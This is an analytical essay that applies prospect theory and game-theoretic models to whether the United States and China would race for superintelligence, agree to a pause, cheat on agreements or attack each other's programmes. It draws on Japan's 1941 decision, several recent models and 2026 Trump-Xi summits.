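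The finding is only weak evidence that Washington will be more cautious than Beijing about AI. China is an autocracy but is not in transition to democracy, and individual features of democracy had different effects on risk-taking.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is a standard example of a state gambling to avoid a loss. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off oil sales. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its own reserves would last two years at most. The American terms for a settlement included withdrawal from China.

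Japan's leaders hoped to seize South-East Asia's oil, defend a ring of islands and fight until the Americans tired of the war and negotiated. They did not expect to conquer the United States, whose economy was several times larger.

Prospect theory explains this by the leaders' reference point. They regarded their conquests in China as Japan's own, so withdrawal looked like a certain loss, and they were willing to gamble heavily to avoid it. The army's argument that withdrawal would waste the lives already lost there fits this account.

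The rival explanation is Fearon's commitment problem. Congress had voted in 1940 to greatly expand the US Navy. Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in 1941, but its planners expected this to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. If Japan waited, it would have less oil and a weaker position, and the United States could demand more. Suppose fighting at once gave Japan a 25 per cent chance of keeping its empire, with war losses equal to 10 per cent of the empire's value, while waiting would leave it with 10 per cent of the empire. Fighting would be worth 15 per cent of the empire's value and waiting 10 per cent, so even a risk-neutral government would attack.

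Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation. The comparison suggests desperation, but even a patient who dislikes risk could choose surgery if they were certain to die without it.

Which explanation fits better depends on whether Japan's leaders trusted the settlement Washington was offering. Withdrawing from China could have restored the oil supply and removed much of the reason to fight before the reserves ran out. If the leaders believed such a deal would last and still rejected it, loss framing explains their choice better. If they expected the United States to use its control of oil to demand further concessions, the commitment problem is enough to explain it. Both may have influenced them, since the army refused to give up China and the navy was watching its fuel run down. Many leaders also underestimated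 how long Americans would be willing to fight, which is a mistake about the odds rather than an attitude to risk.

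## The race to advanced AI as a gamble

After a government has gambled, as Japan's did in 1941, it is hard to tell why. For a race to advanced AI, a simple calculation can show how risk-seeking a government would have to be to race for that reason alone.

### How much a government must like risk

Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that strikes both countries. Victory is worth 1 and subordination to the winner is worth 0. An equal settlement gives each country half the prize and removes the danger. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of the real odds.

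If a catastrophe is no worse than subordination, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 to each government, which prefers to race only if its exponent a is above about 1.23, as before. If a catastrophe is worth −1, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15 = 0.275, and a government prefers to race only if its exponent is above about 1.86. A government with an exponent of about 1.86 would give up a certain half of the prize for any gamble that carried no risk of catastrophe and offered more than a 27.5 per cent chance of winning the whole prize.

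The table gives the exponent above which a government would rather race than accept half, for other beliefs about the danger.

| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Catastrophe worth 0 | Catastrophe worth −1 | Catastrophe worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| 15% | 1.23 | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| 30% | 1.51 | 4.32 | No exponent is high enough |

A government's beliefs about the danger therefore matter at least as much as its taste for gambling. A mild liking for risk is enough to make officials gamble if they think a catastrophe is unlikely or no worse than defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might come to think this way, as people who said "Better dead than Red" did during the Cold War. Such officials might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

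A settlement may also leave some danger, for example from a secret project. If the settlement carried a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe worth −1, the exponent needed to prefer racing would fall from 1.86 to about 1.55.

A deal can be easier to reach when one side is more likely to win the race, though the split would be unequal. Suppose both governments have an exponent of 2 and a catastrophe is worth −1. In an even race, each demands at least 52 per cent of the prize, so they cannot agree. If one has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it demands about 66.7 per cent and its rival will concede up to 67.6 per cent, so they could agree on 67 per cent, but the margin is narrow.

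### A moratorium that still has a winner

Roussel and colleagues ask when governments would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two governments each choose whether to race or pause. A government that pauses puts safety first and loses speed, but it can still win, so even a mutual pause ends with one winner.

Four quantities determine what each government does:

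- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory is. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects the result.

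If both governments make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while a winner that paused has none. They chose 15 per cent because, although median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, between 38 and 51 per cent of surveyed AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. They acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

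When the rival pauses, a government does best to pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1,

where P is now that government's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing while the rival races requires a higher C. For two evenly matched governments, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Least C to pause if the rival pauses | Least C to pause even if the rival races |
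|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

These thresholds separate what Roussel and colleagues call "worlds". In the first row, if C is below 1.59, both governments race whatever the other does, which is the Preemption world. Between 1.59 and 8.86, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. This is the Trust world, where diplomacy can decide the outcome. Above 8.86, both pause whatever the other does, which is Safe Harmony.

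The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when the capability gap is large. Suppose σ is 0.1, C is 2, and the frontrunner would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. If the laggard races, pausing lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 90 to 67 per cent, but it also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent, so the frontrunner prefers to pause. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

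### The risk attitude inside the payoffs

C and W both contain an attitude to risk, although neither is labelled as one. When the winner takes everything, a government with a C of 1 is indifferent between certain subordination and an even chance of victory or catastrophe. More generally, it would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 1/(1 + C) to escape subordination, which is 39 per cent at the threshold of 1.59. Two evenly matched governments that would refuse a risk that high could therefore sustain a pause, provided each trusted the other to pause.

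W depends on how much a government values a partial share. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefits, W is 0.7 for a risk-neutral government. For a government with an exponent of 2, that share is worth 0.09, so W is 0.91. With σ at 0.1, this increase in W raises the C needed to keep a mutual pause from 0.81 to about 1.36.

A mutual pause may nevertheless suit gamblers better than an equal division, because it is a gamble for the whole prize. Suppose the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is worth −1 and both governments have an exponent of 2. In an even contest, each government values an equal division at 0.25, an unrestrained race at 0.275 and a mutual pause at 0.5. Diplomats who failed to agree on shares might still agree on a slower and safer race, which would work like a lottery without the damage of a fight. The losing side would still have to accept the result. Roussel and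 colleagues avoid this difficulty by ending the game once one country has superintelligence, but they acknowledge that in reality the loser might later build its own.

### Why luck favours a pause

A mutual pause also requires each government to resist racing while the other pauses. In the even contest with a C of 1, a government that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time if σ is 0.1. Racing is then worth 0.57, more than the 0.5 from a mutual pause, so the pause collapses. If σ is 0.2, luck matters more and the lone racer wins only 68 per cent of the time. Racing is then worth about 0.48, so both governments keep to the pause.

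In effect, σ measures how much an advantage in speed helps. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, which excludes the possibility that nobody succeeds.

Both governments face risk rather than ambiguity here, because they know σ and can calculate exact odds from it. If they knew only that σ was between 0.1 and 0.2, the effect would depend on their attitude to unknown odds and on what they expected of each other. A government that judges by the worst case would value racing against a paused rival at 0.48 and keep to the pause, while one that judges by the best case would value it at 0.57 and race. But if the cautious government expected its rival to race, it would value pausing at 0.06 and racing at 0.275, so it would race too. Caution about σ therefore helps to maintain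 a pause when the governments trust each other to keep it, but does little to bring one about.

Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising as people take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters by researchers, the founding of AI safety institutes and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This evidence about C is indirect, since people may worry because they think a catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. It also mainly concerns researchers and the public. Their list also includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

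### When defeat and catastrophe count the same

Aarne and Petrie reach a hopeful conclusion about a different choice. In their model, two powers have already agreed to limit AI development, using chips that can prove how they have been used, and each decides whether to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race that follows cheating is worth U, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If q is the risk of catastrophe and p is the cheater's chance of winning, cheating does not pay as long as

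U × (1 − q) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U is at most 1.5 and q at least 0.1. With those values, the agreement holds unless a power thinks it has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning by cheating first. They think a power is unlikely to be that confident if the chips expose cheating quickly.

The low value of U implies an aversion to risk. If the agreement gives each side half of the prize, U equals 2^a. A U of 1.5 therefore corresponds to an exponent of about 0.58, while a risk-neutral power would have a U of 2. With the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from the illustration, the results are:

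| Exponent | Value of winning (U) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 2 | 59% |
| 1.23 | 2.35 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 29% |

A power with an exponent of 2 would therefore break the agreement even if inspectors caught it immediately and left it with only an even chance. Aarne and Petrie recognise that their result is sensitive to U, and note that a higher risk of catastrophe could offset a higher U.

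One of their formulas makes agreements among gamblers look safer than they are. They write that once q, the risk of catastrophe, exceeds 1/U, cheating is not worthwhile however likely the cheater is to win. But their own condition implies that the threshold is 1 − 1/U. If U is 4, the risk would have to exceed 75 per cent, not 25.

They also concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They expect that allowing for this could make cheating more tempting, because defeat would be less bad than they assumed. But if defeat stays at 0 and catastrophe becomes worse, cheating becomes less tempting. With a U of 1.5, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a 74 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth about 1.0 if a catastrophe is worth 0, and about 0.9 if it is worth −1. Whether the correction favours the agreement depends on where the value of defeat lies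 between that of an equal agreement and that of a catastrophe.

### Attacking a rival's programme

A government that fears losing the race can also gamble by attacking. Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which one state might attack another over AGI. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding for preventive attacks in general.

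A liking for risk would push in the same direction. Suppose a government holds half of the prize and sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will gain a monopoly and leave it with nothing. An attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the monopoly and otherwise changes nothing, except that it could start a nuclear war worth −10. A risk-neutral government would attack if it put the risk of nuclear war below about 1.4 per cent. A risk-seeking government with an exponent of 2 would attack only if it put the risk below about 0.7 per cent, because it places less value on the half it would be protecting.

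Suppose the government holds the monopoly itself and sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will catch up and reduce it to half. With the same odds of success, a risk-neutral government would again accept a risk of about 1.4 per cent, but one with an exponent of 2 would accept about 2.1 per cent, because a gambler minds losing total control most. A country trying to stop a rival's breakthrough might still take large risks if it saw its present position as its reference point.

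Attacks may also fail to achieve much. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage, and hope the threat will deter such bids. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike.

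Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think either government might take a similar risk rather than let its rival gain a decisive lead. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into a war more easily if the two countries were racing.

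In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) draws from the RAND research a dilemma about what to tell leaders. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack, but not telling them leaves them unprepared. In terms of the model from Roussel and colleagues, the effect of informing leaders depends on which belief changes. Convincing them that the winner will dominate raises W and the temptation to race or attack. If they instead come to believe that losing control of the system would be far worse than losing the race, C rises and the case for a pause gets stronger.

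### What nuclear weapons would leave the winner

Fearon doubts that the winner would dominate at all. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and economic growth from AGI would not change that.

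To escape this vulnerability, a country would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block every one of them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. The rival could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, hide weapons on the seabed, or smuggle them into the attacker's country, where even a perfect missile shield would not stop them.

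*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to be less certain. It describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, long before the newest American missile submarines were due to retire. Fearon also lists countermeasures that don't depend on submarines, but a state would need time to adopt them, and rapid progress might not leave enough.

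If Fearon is right, gamblers have much less to gain from the race. Suppose nuclear weapons let the loser keep 30 per cent of the prize, leaving the winner with 70. In the illustration, where an equal settlement removes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the exponent needed to prefer racing rises from 1.23 to about 2.07 if a catastrophe is worth 0. If a catastrophe is worth −1, no exponent makes racing preferable. Fearon therefore sees no case for an all-out race or a pre-emptive attack, although he says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own.

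Risk attitudes still matter when both sides have nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a government would win everything, worth 1, if its rival backed down, and nuclear war is worth −10. Rather than settle for half, a risk-neutral government would accept up to a 4.5 per cent risk of war. A risk-seeking government with an exponent of 2 would accept up to 6.8 per cent, so it could outbid an equally strong rival that is risk-neutral. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but he does not rule out a "highly risk-acceptant" leader. He worries more about two states that each fear the other will strike first in a crisis.

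That fear depends on what leaders believe. In the same volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack because it thinks its rival is about to gain a disarming capability, even if no such capability is possible. Fearon's argument would therefore restrain governments only if they accepted it.

### Slogans and summits

Some American statements present AI as all or nothing. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note his administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance".

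Washington's conduct has been less consistent. The Trump administration has allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions, but a government that saw every Chinese advance as a step towards its own subordination would hardly sell China better chips. The permission may matter less than it seems, since Stan (2026) reported on 19 September, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, that chips with American licences were still not reaching China. Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing.

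Trump and Xi met again at the White House on 24 September. Xi called for AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

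They had a similar exchange in Shenzhen in November, covered in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

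These agreements show that both leaders see some outcomes as bad for both countries, which is a necessary starting point for any agreement to slow down. But they do not settle the race, because they do not limit anyone's chips or research. Even two governments that each wanted total control could agree to avoid an accidental war.

China's calls for cooperation are also weak evidence of its aims. The country that is behind gains more from limits on the leader, so Beijing might call for safeguards whether it wanted an equal share or time to catch up. China's actions are better evidence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who traces the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely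 to people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from the story.

There is some evidence that China is racing. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The plan is the company's rather than the government's, but Beijing has not stopped it. On the other hand, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* offers another reason why China might not be racing, which is that more of its influential figures doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In that case, its restraint could end if they changed their minds. IAPS also expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, so Beijing might learn of a breakthrough quickly.

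### Other reasons to race

A government's choice to race would not show that it liked risk. In the illustration with a catastrophe worth −1, a risk-neutral government values racing at 0.275 and an equal settlement at 0.5, so it settles. Several changes could make it race instead, and only one of them is a change in its attitude to risk.

| Reason for racing | What it would take | What might change the choice |
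|---|---|---|
| Liking for risk | An exponent above 1.86 | A larger share, or an enforceable gamble without the danger |
| Optimism | A believed chance of winning above 76% | Evidence about both countries' capabilities |
| Disbelief in catastrophe | A believed risk near zero, plus slight optimism or liking for risk | Evidence that developers could lose control |
| Distrust | A believed chance below 65% that the settlement will hold | Inspections, or penalties for cheating |

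The figure for distrust assumes that if the settlement fails, the rival races alone and wins, with the same 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Disbelief in the danger would not be enough on its own to make a risk-neutral government race, because without any danger an even race and an equal share are worth the same to it. But the additional motive can be slight. If officials put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, they would race once they thought their chance of winning was above about 52 per cent.

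Trump's words suggest optimism more than a taste for gambling. Rendall and colleagues also quote him as saying "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." A president who believes this does not think he is choosing between half the prize and an even chance of all of it. Rendall and colleagues add that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended, which suggests that it does not believe in the danger. His public statements may not reveal what he thinks in private, since admitting that the odds were even would weaken his position in negotiations.

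Disbelief may be common among officials who have to judge conflicting claims. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, and none was confident they could predict how AI would change the field. The retired general Jack Shanahan described decision-makers as torn between claims that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers". The second claim is long out of date, but an official who still partly believes it has little reason to fear a race.

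Distrust would be harder to remove with evidence about AI alone. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that an agreement needs a large penalty for breaking it, and that mainly the international community can impose one. Other countries could punish a small state this way, but would find it much harder to punish the United States or China, especially if that country had just won the race. The rival would have to impose most of the penalty while it was still strong enough to respond.

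The two governments' reactions to specific proposals would reveal more than their slogans do. If Washington refused an equal division even though it trusted the inspections and accepted that the odds were even and the danger real, optimism, disbelief and distrust could not explain the refusal. A liking for risk would then be a serious possibility, as would a president's fear of losing office over the deal. Neither government has yet publicly proposed such a division to the other.
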